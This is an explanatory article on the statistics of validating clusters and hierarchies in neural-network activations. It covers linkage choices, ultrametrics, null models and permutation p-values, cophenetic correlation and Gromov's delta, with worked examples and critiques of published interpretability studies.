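# Testing whether clusters and hierarchies found in neural activations are real

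## What a claim of clusters or hierarchy in neural activations asserts

Cluster analysis sorts objects into groups whose members resemble one another more than they resemble outsiders. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside trained artificial neural networks, apply it to activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. They publish the resulting groups, or trees of groups, as findings about how the network organises words, images or ideas. The central difficulty is that a clustering algorithm returns groups from any table of numbers, so a researcher who calls the groups real has to explain what "real" means and which test supports the claim.

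### From activations to a table

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. An activation is one of those numbers for a particular input, and a neuron is the unit that produces it. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces a list of activations, called an activation vector, for each token. Stacking the vectors of many items gives an activation matrix, with one row per item and one column per dimension of the vectors.

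In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) built such matrices from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They drew 250,000 sentences from news text, filtered out very common words and words that appeared only once, and kept about 210,000 tokens. They recorded each token's vector at every layer, and when BERT had split a word into pieces, they averaged the pieces' vectors. They then clustered the rows of each layer's matrix into 1,000 groups.

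A row can also represent a neuron instead of a token. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave each neuron a row that records how strongly it responds to each of many text samples. They sorted neurons and texts together into modules, so that the neurons in a module respond strongly to the texts in it.

Researchers also cluster attention patterns and attention heads. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and its attention pattern for a given text is a triangular grid of weights over earlier positions. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (Katzy, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) clusters these grids separately for each head in StarCoder2, a family of models that write code. A second network compresses each grid into 512 numbers, a dimension-reduction algorithm reduces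 these to eight, and a density-based algorithm groups roughly 110,000 grids per head. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) instead clusters heads from ESM-3, a protein model, into three groups using k-means, which assigns each item to the nearest group average.

Unembedding vectors are part of the network's weights, so they do not vary with the input. A language model has one for every token it can output, and it scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of that token's unembedding vector and the final activation vector. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) studies more than 900 concepts from WordNet in the space of these unembedding vectors. WordNet is a hand-built dictionary that links each word sense to a more general one, so *dog* is below *mammal* and *mammal* is below *animal*.

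Lastly, a study can cluster the features of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large stock. Each direction is a feature, and many features respond to a recognisable theme. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) clusters such features by the sentences that activate them. It drops the tenth of samples with the lowest total activation, and its clustering criterion includes a term for how features are distributed over the network's layers. If the clusters line up with layers, some of that alignment may come from the criterion. Every study makes choices like these before it finds any clusters.

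### Distance, partition and hierarchy

Clustering needs a distance, a number for how unlike two items are. The vectors (1, 1) and (3, 3) are 2.83 apart by Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. Their cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between them, is zero. So an item's nearest neighbours in the same activation matrix can change with the choice of distance.

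Anisotropy, the concentration of a matrix's variance in a few directions, also complicates claims about clusters. A direction that holds half of the total variance also contributes half of the average squared Euclidean distance between two randomly chosen items. Two items may then be close mainly because they have similar values along one direction out of several hundred. An algorithm that has to return two groups will tend to split a single elongated cloud across the middle, even though there is no gap there.

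A partition divides items into non-overlapping clusters. Yu and colleagues require that every neuron and every sample belong to exactly one module and that no module be empty. Their algorithm enforces these conditions for a number of modules that the researcher sets in advance, so it returns that number of modules whatever the matrix contains. With five modules in the smallest of their three models, the algorithm scored 31.4 on their objective (average activation within modules, multiplied by a measure of how balanced the module sizes are), and k-means scored 19.2. This difference shows only that the algorithm did better than k-means on that objective. To support a claim about the network, a researcher would need to compare the algorithm's score with the score it would reach on a matrix without modules.

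A hierarchy is a set of clusters nested inside larger clusters. Researchers usually build one by agglomerative clustering, which starts with single items and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until only one remains. Because it always continues to that point, the method produces a complete tree even from random numbers. In a tree built from BERT's activations, Dalvi and colleagues found a branch joining two clusters of decimal numbers, one for percentages and one for sums of money.

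When people speak of a hierarchy of concepts, they often mean that some concepts are more general than others, which is different from concepts being near each other in a tree. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, start from generality. They allow a concept several parents and require that the presence of the specific concept imply the presence of the general one, so an image that activates a *tennis racket* feature should also activate *tennis*. A tree of nearest neighbours can fail this requirement. Grandien and colleagues measure the share of inputs activating the child feature that also activate the parent. In autoencoders trained on visual data, they found that activity in the specific feature often suppresses the general one, which systematically damages the hierarchy.

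### Five meanings of "real"

Hennig (2015) argues in *What are the true clusters?* that no definition of a true cluster suits every purpose. Someone sorting a picture archive so that one image can represent each group needs compact groups, whether or not their boundaries exist outside the archive. Hennig calls this kind of aim constructive. A biologist delimiting species has a realist aim, because the distinction is supposed to hold whether or not anyone runs the analysis. Claims about what a network has learned are usually realist. Even then, the data alone cannot settle which distinction counts. Hennig observes that male and female is a meaningful division of human beings, yet it may not appear in the answers to an attitude survey.

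He lists thirteen properties that a researcher might want clusters to have, and some of them conflict in some datasets. For neural activations, five meanings of "real" cover most of what researchers claim.

| The structure is real because it... | What else could explain the finding | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| is more than noise around one group | The algorithm cut up a single cloud of points | Validity indices; comparison with simulated data that have one group |
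| came from training | The inputs or the architecture produce it without learning | The same analysis on the raw inputs, or on a network with random weights |
| recurs | An accident of one sample or one training run | New samples, training seeds and checkpoints |
| matches categories known independently | The analyst reads meaning into arbitrary groups | Agreement with an outside classification, compared with shuffled labels |
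| plays a part in the network's computation | A by-product without effect on the output | Intervention: alter the structure and measure the output |

A claim of clusters can be true in some of these senses and false in another, as an invented example shows. A researcher gives a language model sentences that contain animal names, and records the activation vectors of 500 names at the first position of a sentence and 500 at the twentieth. The vectors form two compact groups, one per position, with empty space between them, unlike a single noisy cloud. The groups appear again with new sentences and with another training seed, and they match word position, which anyone can check. But this model adds a position vector to every token before the first layer, and the groups are just as distinct in a copy whose weights are still random, so training is not needed to produce them.

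The same 1,000 vectors also spread along one direction, from small animals to large ones, without a gap. The claim that they form "small" and "large" clusters fails, because a single stretched cloud accounts for the split. But when the researcher moves the vector for *mouse* towards the large end, the model completes the sentence with words that suit an elephant, so the network uses this direction even though there are no clusters along it.

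The origin of a structure is harder to determine outside invented cases. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes how standard interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. A structure that random weights cannot reproduce may still reveal little about the particular network. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes tree-like geometry to how often words appear together. If that is right, training did produce the tree, and it would pass a comparison with a random network, but it would describe English text as much as the model.

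Katzy and colleagues fed the trained StarCoder2 models tokens drawn uniformly at random instead of code and looked at the resulting attention patterns. Few recognisable shapes remained. The square blocks seen on real code were absent, although one pattern still resembled the diagonal stripes of a cluster found on real code. This comparison, made by visual inspection, suggests that the blocks depend on structured input. Because the models kept their trained weights, the test cannot separate the effect of training from that of the architecture.

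Recurrence can also mean several things. Hennig notes that stability can refer to new data from the same population, added noise, or a different clustering algorithm. For neural networks, it can also refer to a different training seed. Clusters that reappear in a new sample of sentences are a stable property of one trained network, but they may be absent from another network trained the same way with a different seed. Hennig also warns that stability is often easier to achieve with few clusters, so a coarse partition can score well while the finer one that interests the researcher does not.

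How well BERT's clusters agree with known categories depends on how agreement is measured. Three annotators examined 279 of the 1,000 clusters from the last layer and judged 87.1% of them meaningful. Dalvi and colleagues also compared all 1,000 clusters with existing classifications, counting a match when at least 90% of a cluster's tokens carried the same label. Parts of speech matched 30% of the clusters, letter case 23% and WordNet 3.9%. When the researchers merged the parts of speech into nine broad classes, the share rose to 50%. Part of the gap arises because some clusters, such as one of soccer players, are narrower than any grammatical tag. But annotators who can propose any label also have far more ways to find a cluster meaningful than a fixed list has to match it. Interpreting the 87.1% therefore requires knowing how often the same annotators would approve of randomly assembled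 groups of words. The annotators also found that 142 of 187 clusters (75.9%) still made sense when combined with their nearest neighbour in the tree, and the natural comparison for that figure is with clusters paired at random.

Evidence that a network uses a structure has to come from interventions. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that parent–child relations are linearly recoverable from the activations of four models in five domains, and that shifting activations along the recovered directions steers the next token. Recoverability alone would not show that later layers use the information, but the steering result shows that they do for these directions. Neither result shows that a clustering algorithm would find the same hierarchy unaided.

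Katzy and colleagues also intervened on the model. They first trained a classifier to predict whether StarCoder2 would complete the code correctly, based on which cluster each head's pattern fell into. Its accuracy ranged from about 55% to 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. They then zeroed the heads that contributed most to the classifier's predictions. On the task of predicting line endings, zeroing a small number of these heads produced a net gain of up to 271 correct predictions in 2,000 trials, while zeroing several hundred made every correct prediction wrong. Zeroing randomly chosen heads caused only a gradual decline. This is good evidence that the selected heads affect the output, but weaker evidence for the clusters, because zeroing a head removes all of its patterns at once and so doesn't test the boundaries between them.

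### Null hypotheses and the Monte Carlo p-value

Many of these tests share one piece of statistical reasoning. The researcher states a null hypothesis, an account of the data in which the claimed structure is absent, and chooses a test statistic, a number that grows with the structure, such as the separation between two clusters. A null model then generates B artificial datasets (or networks) for which the null hypothesis holds, and the researcher runs the whole analysis on each of them, clustering included. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the real one. Its Monte Carlo version, so called because it relies on random draws, is

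p = (1 + number of null results at least as extreme as the real one) / (B + 1)

If B = 99 and no null result is at least as extreme as the real one, p is 1/100, the smallest value that 99 draws can give. If three null results are at least as extreme, p is 4/100.

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show why it matters to add one to both the count and the number of draws, B. Under the null hypothesis the real dataset is one more draw from the same source, so its result is equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking and has a 1/(B + 1) chance of coming first. Dividing the count by B instead gives zero whenever no null result reaches the real one, and it rejects true null hypotheses too often. With 20 draws and a threshold of 0.05, its false alarm rate by their formula is 2/21, or 9.5%. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives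 the conditions and proofs for null models that permute the data, and shows that dividing the count by the number of draws is correct if the original arrangement is included in both.

A single test needs few null draws. With B = 20, the p-value can already be as low as 0.048, which helps when each draw means re-randomizing and re-analysing a network. Running many tests requires far more draws per test. Phipson and Smyth describe a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each. Even if no gene had any effect, the shortcut would give about 30 genes a p-value of exactly zero, and no correction for multiple testing could remove them. If a researcher tested all 1,920 attention heads in the largest StarCoder2 model for clusters and applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, each head would need at least 38,399 null draws before any head could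 pass.

A low p-value is evidence only against the null model used to compute it, and it does not measure how large the structure is. For example, the two position groups among the animal names have p = 0.01 against 99 datasets simulated from a single cloud, because none of those datasets is as well separated as the real data. But if 59 of 99 re-randomized copies of the network separate the positions at least as well as the trained network does, the same groups have p = 0.60.

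## Why agglomerative clustering draws a tree from any data

When a study reports a tree of concepts, the first alternative explanation to examine is the clustering procedure itself. Agglomerative clustering starts from a table of distances and takes five steps:

1. Put each of the n items in a cluster of its own.
2. Find the two clusters that are closest to each other.
3. Merge them, and record the distance between them as the height of the merge.
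4. Calculate the distance from the new cluster to each of the others.
5. Go back to step 2 unless only one cluster is left.

Each merge joins two clusters into one, so n items always form a single binary tree after n − 1 merges. The procedure never tests whether two clusters belong together, so it imposes a hierarchy even on data that have none. For instance, the 1,000 clusters that Dalvi and colleagues found in each layer of BERT would form one tree after 999 further merges, whatever the activations were. The existence of a branch is therefore not evidence of anything, and any evidence has to come from which clusters the branch joins and at what height.

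Murtagh and Contreras (2011), in *Methods of Hierarchical Clustering*, describe agglomerative clustering as greedy, meaning that it takes the best merge available at each step and never reverses it. An early merge based on a tiny difference in distance stays in the tree, and all later merges build on it.

### Four linkages applied to four points

Step 4 needs a linkage, the rule that sets the distance between two clusters from the distances between their members. Of the four common linkages, single linkage takes the smallest distance between a member of one cluster and a member of the other, complete linkage takes the largest, and average linkage takes the mean over all such pairs. Ward linkage instead merges the two clusters whose merger least increases the sum of squared distances between items and their cluster means. If the clusters have sizes a and b and their means are a distance m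 apart, the increase is ab/(a + b) × m².

Suppose four points lie on a line, with A at 0, B at 1, C at 2.1 and D at 3.3. The distances between neighbours are 1, 1.1 and 1.2, so the points are nearly evenly spaced and have no obvious groups, like a few of the animal names that spread from small to large without a gap.

All four linkages first merge A and B, which are 1 apart, but their later merges differ. Under average linkage, C is 1.6 from the new cluster, the mean of its distances to A (2.1) and B (1.1). C is only 1.2 from D, so those two merge next. The last merge joins the two pairs at 2.2, the mean of the four distances between them (2.1, 3.3, 1.1 and 2.3). Under single linkage, C is 1.1 from the first cluster, which is closer than D, so C joins A and B. D then joins all three at 1.2.

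| Linkage | Merge heights | Resulting tree |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 1, 1.1, 1.2 | A chain: A with B, then C, then D |
| Complete | 1, 1.2, 3.3 | Two pairs, A with B and C with D |
| Average | 1, 1.2, 2.2 | The same two pairs |
| Ward | 0.5, 0.72, 4.84 | The same two pairs |

Three of the four dendrograms show two pairs with a long branch above them. In the Ward tree, the last merge is almost seven times as high as the one before, so a reader who saw only that tree could easily conclude that the data contain two well-separated groups. The ratio is this large partly because Ward's rule uses squared distances. Many programs instead plot the square root of twice the rise, which gives the same merges heights of 1, 1.2 and 3.11 and reduces the ratio to 2.6.

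The single-linkage tree is closer to the truth here, because its nearly equal heights reflect the nearly equal gaps. But single linkage has a well-known weakness called chaining. A few stray items that form a bridge between two dense groups can join them at a low height, because single linkage uses only the distance between the closest pair. Complete linkage avoids long chains, but it can put an item in a cluster with others that are further away than some items outside it. For example, C shares a cluster with D, which is 1.2 away, but not with B, which is 1.1 away.

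A single update formula covers all these rules. When clusters i and j merge, the distance from the merged cluster to any other cluster k is

d(i ∪ j, k) = αᵢ d(i, k) + αⱼ d(j, k) + β d(i, j) + γ |d(i, k) − d(j, k)|

where the choice of linkage fixes the coefficients α, β and γ. For the distance from C to the cluster of A and B, single, complete and average linkage all set both α coefficients to ½ and β to 0, and they differ only in γ. Setting γ to −½ gives 1.1, the minimum. Setting it to +½ gives 2.1, the maximum, and zero gives 1.6. So the tidy pairs in the average-linkage tree depend on the value of one coefficient that the researcher chose before looking at any data.

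### The ultrametric inequality

The cophenetic distance between two items is the height at which the tree first joins them. For the four points, the cophenetic distances differ considerably from the input distances.

| Pair | Original distance | Cophenetic, average linkage | Cophenetic, single linkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B–C | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| C–D | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| A–C | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
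| B–D | 2.3 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| A–D | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

In the average-linkage tree, B is as far from C as A is from D, although A and D are three times as far apart on the line. This loss of detail is unavoidable because a tree with n − 1 merges has at most n − 1 different heights, while n items form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. With 1,000 items, at most 999 heights represent 499,500 distances.

Cophenetic distances also obey a rule that ordinary distances usually break. Ordinary distances satisfy the triangle inequality, which says that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. Cophenetic distances, written u, satisfy the stronger ultrametric inequality:

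u(x, z) ≤ max{u(x, y), u(y, z)}

for any three items x, y and z. Put differently, in every triangle the two longest sides are equal. The reason lies in how a tree joins three items. Two of them, say x and y, merge first, at some height h. The third joins them later, at a height H that is at least h, and this is its cophenetic distance to both. The three sides of the triangle are therefore h, H and H.

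The original data can be far from this pattern. The distances between A, B and C are 1, 1.1 and 2.1, and 2.1 is larger than both of the others. No three separate points on a line can satisfy the inequality, because the longest distance is always the sum of the other two. The tree distances in a dendrogram of those points still satisfy it. If a researcher reports that the tree distances among a model's concepts are ultrametric, the report describes only the algorithm's output. The researcher can learn about the activations by measuring how close the original distances are to being ultrametric.

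*The Shape of Data and Probability Measures* (2015) states that each dendrogram on a finite set of items corresponds to exactly one ultrametric, and vice versa. This correspondence assumes that a later merge is never lower than an earlier one in the same branch. A tree that breaks this rule has an inversion. Centroid linkage, which measures the distance between cluster means, can produce one. Suppose three points are each 1 apart. Two merge at height 1, and their mean is 0.87 from the third point, so the second merge is lower than the first.

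Murtagh and Contreras explain that single, complete, average and Ward linkage can't produce inversions. For the first three, this is because the algorithm merges the two closest clusters, i and j, so every other cluster is at least as far from i and from j as i and j are from each other. The merged cluster's distance to any other cluster is the minimum, maximum or mean of such distances, so it can't be less than the height of the merge.

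In single linkage, the cophenetic distance between two items is the smallest t for which one can walk from one to the other through the data without any step longer than t. The longest step on the walk from A to D through B and C is 1.2, which is the height in the table. *On Hamming-Lipschitz Type Stability of the Subdominant (Minmax) Ultrametric* (2026) describes these distances as the largest ultrametric that nowhere exceeds the original distances. So if no original distance changes by more than some small amount, no single-linkage height does either. Average and complete linkage do not have this property.

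### Small changes and ties

The four points show how much the missing property can matter. When C moves from 2.1 to 2.01, average linkage still returns two pairs, with B and C joined at a height of about 2.16. When C moves another 0.02, to 1.99, B and C become the closest two points and merge first, at 0.99. A then joins them at about 1.50 and D at about 2.30, so the two pairs disappear. This shift of 0.02 in one point cuts the cophenetic distance between B and C by more than half. Under single linkage, the same shift changes no height by more than 0.02.

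Wu, Bien and Panigrahi (2026), in *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence*, attribute this sensitivity to the greedy choice of merges and warn that it makes real structure hard to tell from accidental patterns. They instead choose merges at random while favouring close pairs, which also leads to a significance test at each merge. In their example of 30 simulated points in two true clusters, a randomized run kept the two clusters at the top of the tree but scrambled the order of merges inside them, so much of the detail below the top split was arbitrary.

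Exact ties create a further problem because the algorithm must choose between equally close merges. *mdendro* (Fernández and Gómez, 2023) discusses four items whose distances match points at 0, 2, 4 and 7 on a line. Average linkage can first merge the points at 0 and 2 or those at 2 and 4. Merging 0 and 2 leads to another tie, so three different trees are possible. In two of them, the point at 7 joins last. In the third, the points at 4 and 7 form a pair, which wrongly suggests that 4 is closer to 7 than to 2. The tree a researcher gets depends on the order of the rows in the table and on the software.

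In larger datasets, tied distances can allow far more trees. In a table of genetic distances between 51 grapevine varieties, the 1,275 pairs take only 11 different values, and Fernández and Gómez counted 11,160 structurally different average-linkage trees. They note that the standard functions in R and MATLAB ignore this problem, while the one in SciPy, a widely used Python library, only warns about it.

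Ties can also change how well a tree matches known categories. In another of their examples, a surveyor had sorted 23 soils into eight types, and a single tie in the distances led to two complete-linkage trees. In one tree, the smallest cluster that contains all five "brown earths" also contains seven soils of other types. In the other tree, that cluster leaves out three of those seven. A researcher scoring the tree against the surveyor's types could get a better or worse match just by swapping two rows of the input.

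Ties should be rare among activation vectors stored at high precision. They are more likely when the rows contain only zeros and ones, such as records of which sparse autoencoder features are active. Rounding the distances also makes ties more likely. A simple check is to shuffle the rows several times, repeat the clustering and see whether the tree changes. If it stays the same, this rules out row order as the source of a branch, but not noise or any other explanation.

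### Noise in many dimensions

Activation vectors often have thousands of dimensions, and random points behave differently there than on a line. Take two points whose d coordinates are all independent draws from a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. In each coordinate, their difference has variance 2. The squared distance between the points therefore has mean 2d and standard deviation 2√(2d), so its relative variation is

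2√(2d) / 2d = √(2/d)

Taking the square root of a quantity roughly halves its relative variation when that variation is small, so the standard deviation of the distance is about 1/√(2d) of its mean. With 2,048 dimensions, the mean distance is about 64 and the standard deviation is about 1, or 1.6% of the mean. In two dimensions, the standard deviation is about half the mean.

Statisticians call this effect the concentration of distances. Every item is almost equally far from every other, so the algorithm chooses its merges based on very small differences, but it still makes all n − 1 of them. With 1,000 such points, the 499,500 pairwise distances run from roughly 59 to 69. Single, complete and average linkage can only return heights between the smallest and largest distance, so all 999 merge heights fall inside that range.

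Ward linkage spreads its heights somewhat more, but a similar limit applies to their average. Each merge increases the within-cluster sum of squares, and these increases add up to the total sum of squared distances from the overall mean. For this kind of noise, the average increase is about 2,048 per merge, which corresponds to a plotted height of 64.

Cropping the height axis can hide how little the heights differ, so starting it at zero guards against one kind of misreading. With the axis starting at zero, the branches of the random tree occupy only the top seventh of the figure, above long bare stems. Starting it at 59 makes the same branches fill the figure, and the noise looks richly structured.

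But it is not sufficient, because real activation matrices rarely spread their variance evenly. For a single Gaussian cloud with variances v₁ to v_d along its separate directions, the derivation above gives the same formula with d replaced by an effective dimension, (v₁ + … + v_d)² / (v₁² + … + v_d²). If one direction holds half the total variance and the other 2,047 share the rest equally, the effective dimension is about 4, and distances vary by roughly a third of their mean.

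When a cloud of points varies much more in some directions than in others, its tree has merges at widely different heights, even if the cloud contains no groups and the height axis starts at zero. This anisotropy alone could therefore explain the long branches in a dendrogram of activations. A fair comparison needs artificial data with the same unequal variances as the real matrix, because activations without groups could still produce longer branches than noise with equal variance in every direction.

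### Three groups drawn as two plus one

Agglomerative clustering can also produce a false hierarchy even when the groups are real. For example, three compact clusters of activation vectors, for colours, tools and countries, might contain the same number of items and be equally far from one another. A partition into three would describe them completely, but the algorithm merges only two clusters at a time, so it has to join two of them first and add the third afterwards.

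In a finite sample, the three average distances will never be exactly equal. Suppose they are 9.98 between colours and tools, 10.00 between colours and countries, and 10.01 between tools and countries. Average linkage joins colours and tools at 9.98 and adds countries at 10.005, the mean of the other two distances. The dendrogram then contains a cluster of colours and tools, which an analyst might well give a name such as "properties of objects". Another sample of sentences could just as easily pair tools with countries.

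The number of possible trees grows quickly with the number of groups. Three groups can be arranged in 3 binary trees, five in 105 and ten in more than 34 million. Even if the ten groups are equally far from each other, the algorithm returns one of these trees, and its output doesn't show that the others would fit about as well. Tests that confirm the ten groups do not confirm the tree above them, because the arrangement of the groups is a separate claim.

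In *Nested partitions from hierarchical clustering statistical validation*, Bongiorno, Miccichè and Mantegna (2019) clustered simulated data, measuring dissimilarity as one minus the correlation between items. In their first dataset, two groups of 30 items joined at a height of 0.95 in the tree, and a third group joined them at 0.96. The researchers then resampled the measurements many times and recalculated both heights. In a third of the resamples, the inner merge was no lower than the outer one, so the data do not support the extra level. When the first two groups joined at 0.88 instead, this happened in only 0.3% of the resamples. Both trees have the same shape, so a reader can tell them apart only by the heights and how much they vary between samples.

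Nearly equal heights are a useful warning sign under average linkage, but Ward linkage can produce a false level with a large gap because its rule depends on cluster sizes as well as distances. For example, suppose three very tight groups have means that are all 10 apart, and two of the groups have 10 items while the third has 1,000. Merging the two small groups raises the sum of squares by 500, whereas merging either of them with the large group would raise it by 990. The small groups merge first, at 500, and the last merge is at about 1,471.

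The tree shows a two-plus-one hierarchy that comes entirely from the group sizes. The same hierarchy would appear in resampled data, because the small groups stay small in each new sample. This matters especially for language models, where some kinds of token are far more frequent than others. Repeating the analysis with the same number of items from each group would test whether size is responsible. In this example, the two rises are identical when the groups are equal in size.

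Fernández and Gómez (2008), in *Solving Non-uniqueness in Agglomerative Hierarchical Clustering Using Multidendrograms*, propose changing the algorithm to merge all tied clusters at once. This removes the arbitrary choice between ties and lets a branch split into three or more, so colours, tools and countries could meet at a single point. Exact ties are rare in continuous data, however, so the researcher still has to decide which differences are too small to matter by choosing how far to round the distances. The three distances above are all 10.0 when rounded to one decimal, and the groups merge together, but at two decimals the distances differ and the false pair returns.

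### Reading a dendrogram

A dendrogram records the order and heights of the merges produced by one linkage and one table of distances. Kimes, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering*, stress that the clusters depend heavily on the choice of linkage and distances. To get clusters from the tree, a researcher cuts it at some height and treats each branch below the cut as a cluster. For the four points, a cut at 1.5 gives two clusters under average linkage but one under single linkage. If the researcher squares all the distances first, average linkage keeps the same two pairs, but the height of the last merge rises from 1.8 to 3.8 times that of the previous one.

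The horizontal order of the items along the bottom of the diagram carries hardly any information. Flipping the two branches at any merge doesn't change the tree, so a dendrogram of n items has 2ⁿ⁻¹ equally correct drawings. The average-linkage tree of the four points has eight, and one of them lists the items as B, A, D, C. A and D are then adjacent, although no other pair of points is further apart. Two concepts that are adjacent in a published figure may therefore have been joined only at the last merge.

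The heights are informative provided the reader knows the linkage. In the average-linkage tree, 2.2 is the mean of the four distances between the two pairs, and in the single-linkage tree, 1.2 is the widest gap in the chain. If a research team publishes the original distance table with the tree, others can rebuild the tree with a different linkage and calculate how well the cophenetic distances correlate with the original ones.

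## Measuring whether activations fit a tree

Arranging the clusters for colours, tools and countries in a tree adds the claim that two of them belong together, separately from the third. Researchers test this claim by comparing the original distances with the distances a tree could produce.

### Cophenetic correlation

The simplest comparison uses the dendrogram itself. The cophenetic correlation is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, over all pairs of items, between the original distance d and the cophenetic distance u:

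r = Σ(d − d̄)(u − ū) / √[Σ(d − d̄)² × Σ(u − ū)²]

where d̄ and ū are the means over all pairs. It reaches 1 when the merge heights follow the original distances along a straight rising line.

For the same four points at 0, 1, 2.1 and 3.3 and their average-linkage tree, the six original distances and the six cophenetic distances both have a mean of 1.83. The sum of products in the numerator is 1.63. The squared deviations add up to 4.07 for the original distances and 1.63 for the cophenetic distances, so r = 1.63/√(4.07 × 1.63), or about 0.63.

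The two figures of 1.63 agree because average linkage sets each merge height to the mean of the distances between the items it joins. For the same reason, r² is the share of the variance in the distances that the tree reproduces, here 40%. Most of the unreproduced variance comes from the last merge, which gives B–C and A–D the same height. Complete linkage also gives a coefficient of 0.63 and single linkage gives 0.58, so the coefficient barely distinguishes a tree with two neat pairs from a chain.

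A low value is reasonable evidence that the dendrogram misrepresents the data, but a high value is much less informative. If a fifth point is added at 30, far from the other four, average linkage builds the same tree as before and attaches the new point last, at a height of 28.4. The correlation rises from 0.63 to 0.998 even though the original four points are no more nested than before, because nearly all the variance now lies between the outlier and the other points.

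Flat groups can also produce a high correlation, r. Suppose there are two groups of 100 activation vectors, with distances of about 64 within a group and 96 between groups, each varying by about 1. The top merge alone accounts for 99.6% of the variance in these distances, so r is at least 0.998 even if the other 198 merges are pure noise. To test whether the lower levels fit, a researcher should recalculate the correlation within each group, which excludes the large gap between groups.

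### The four-point condition

A dendrogram is a restrictive kind of tree because all its leaves are equally far from the root. Distances can fit a tree without meeting that condition. Suppose leaves A and B join at one fork, on branches of length 1 and 2, while leaves C and D join at another, on branches of length 1 and 3. A branch of length 2 connects the forks. The distance between two leaves is the length of the path between them, so A is 3 from B and 6 from D.

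Four items can be split into two pairs in three ways. For each way, add the distance within one pair to the distance within the other:

- AB + CD = 3 + 4 = 7
- AC + BD = 4 + 7 = 11
- AD + BC = 6 + 5 = 11

Four leaves of a tree can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives a sum of the two within-pair distances. The two largest sums are equal because both count the branch connecting the two forks twice. The smallest sum omits that branch, and its pairs are the leaves that share a fork. In any tree with path-length distances, the two largest sums are equal for every choice of four items, which is called the four-point condition. Conversely, any table of distances that satisfies the condition for every four items fits some tree exactly.

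Real distances rarely satisfy the four-point condition exactly, and Gromov's δ measures how far they are from satisfying it. Four items can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives a sum of the two within-pair distances. For those four items, δ is half the difference between the largest sum and the second largest. The name δ-hyperbolicity comes from hyperbolic space, where the available room grows exponentially with distance, as the number of branches does in a tree. Because δ doubles when all distances double, researchers usually divide it by the diameter, the largest distance in the set.

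| Four items | The three sums | δ | δ / diameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves of the tree above | 7, 11, 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Points at 0, 1, 2.1 and 3.3 | 2.2, 4.4, 4.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Four items all 1 apart | 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Corners of a square with side 1 | 2, 2, 2.83 | 0.41 | 0.29 |

Only the first row describes what most people would call a hierarchy. The four points on the line have an ideal δ because a line is a tree without side branches, and the equidistant items have one because they fit a star, with four equal branches meeting at the centre. The points on the line have only a mediocre cophenetic correlation because that measure requires all items to be at the same depth.

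### How δ falls without any nesting

Neural activations can come close to either of these trivial cases. In 2,048 dimensions with equal variance, random points are all about 64 apart, give or take 1. The three sums for any four of them are almost equal, and δ averages about 0.4, less than 1% of the typical distance, so pure noise looks extremely tree-like by this measure simply because it has many dimensions.

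Anisotropy also lowers the ratio of δ to the diameter. Stretching the square along one diagonal until that diagonal is ten times as long as the other reduces the ratio from 0.29 to 0.05, because the corners lie closer to a single line. An activation matrix with most of its variance in one direction can therefore have a small ratio whether or not its items form a tree. A single outlier can also lower the ratio by increasing the diameter. Adding a fifth point 100 units from the original square reduces the ratio for the whole set to below 0.02.

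The number of items also has to match. Gromov's definition takes the largest δ over all sets of four items. Adding items can raise this maximum but never lower it, although it may raise the diameter too. A thousand items contain about 41 billion sets of four, so researchers generally sample them, and the maximum tends to be larger in a larger sample. Some researchers average over the sample instead, which gives a smaller number.

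A value of δ means little until the researcher has computed it in the same way for artificial data that have the same number of items and dimensions, and whose dimensions have the same variances and correlations. If δ is clearly smaller for the real activations than for these matched data, dimension and anisotropy do not explain the fit, but a chain still could.

### Claims that token vectors are hyperbolic

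*Hyperbolic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Yang, B B et al., 2024) measured δ for the token embeddings in each prompt, which are the vectors a model looks up for tokens before its first layer. The paper concluded that the embeddings have significant tree-like properties and used this to motivate a fine-tuning method that works in hyperbolic space. But a prompt may contain only dozens of tokens, and the embeddings of LLaMA3-8B, one of the models tested, have 4,096 dimensions. Unrelated vectors would be nearly equidistant in that many dimensions, which also produces a low δ, so a low δ can't support the conclusion without a matched comparison.

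Yang and colleagues also use the length of the vectors as evidence. In LLaMA3-8B, the average length is 0.353 for function words such as *to* and *is*, 0.456 for question words, 0.499 for category nouns such as *animal* and *fruit*, and 0.569 for specific words such as *dog* and *apple*. They interpret this increase as a sign that general concepts lie near the centre and specific ones further out.

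Word frequency offers a simpler explanation, since the groups also run from common to rare. The function words occurred about 4,900 times on average in the texts the researchers counted, and the specific words about 97 times. The comparison between the last two groups is the closest to a concept hierarchy, but their average lengths in LLaMA-13B are almost the same, at 1.494 and 1.501. Even a reliable difference in length would only order words along one scale, without showing that *dog* belongs under *animal* and *apple* under *fruit*. The researchers acknowledge that skewed word frequencies do not by themselves guarantee a hierarchical embedding.

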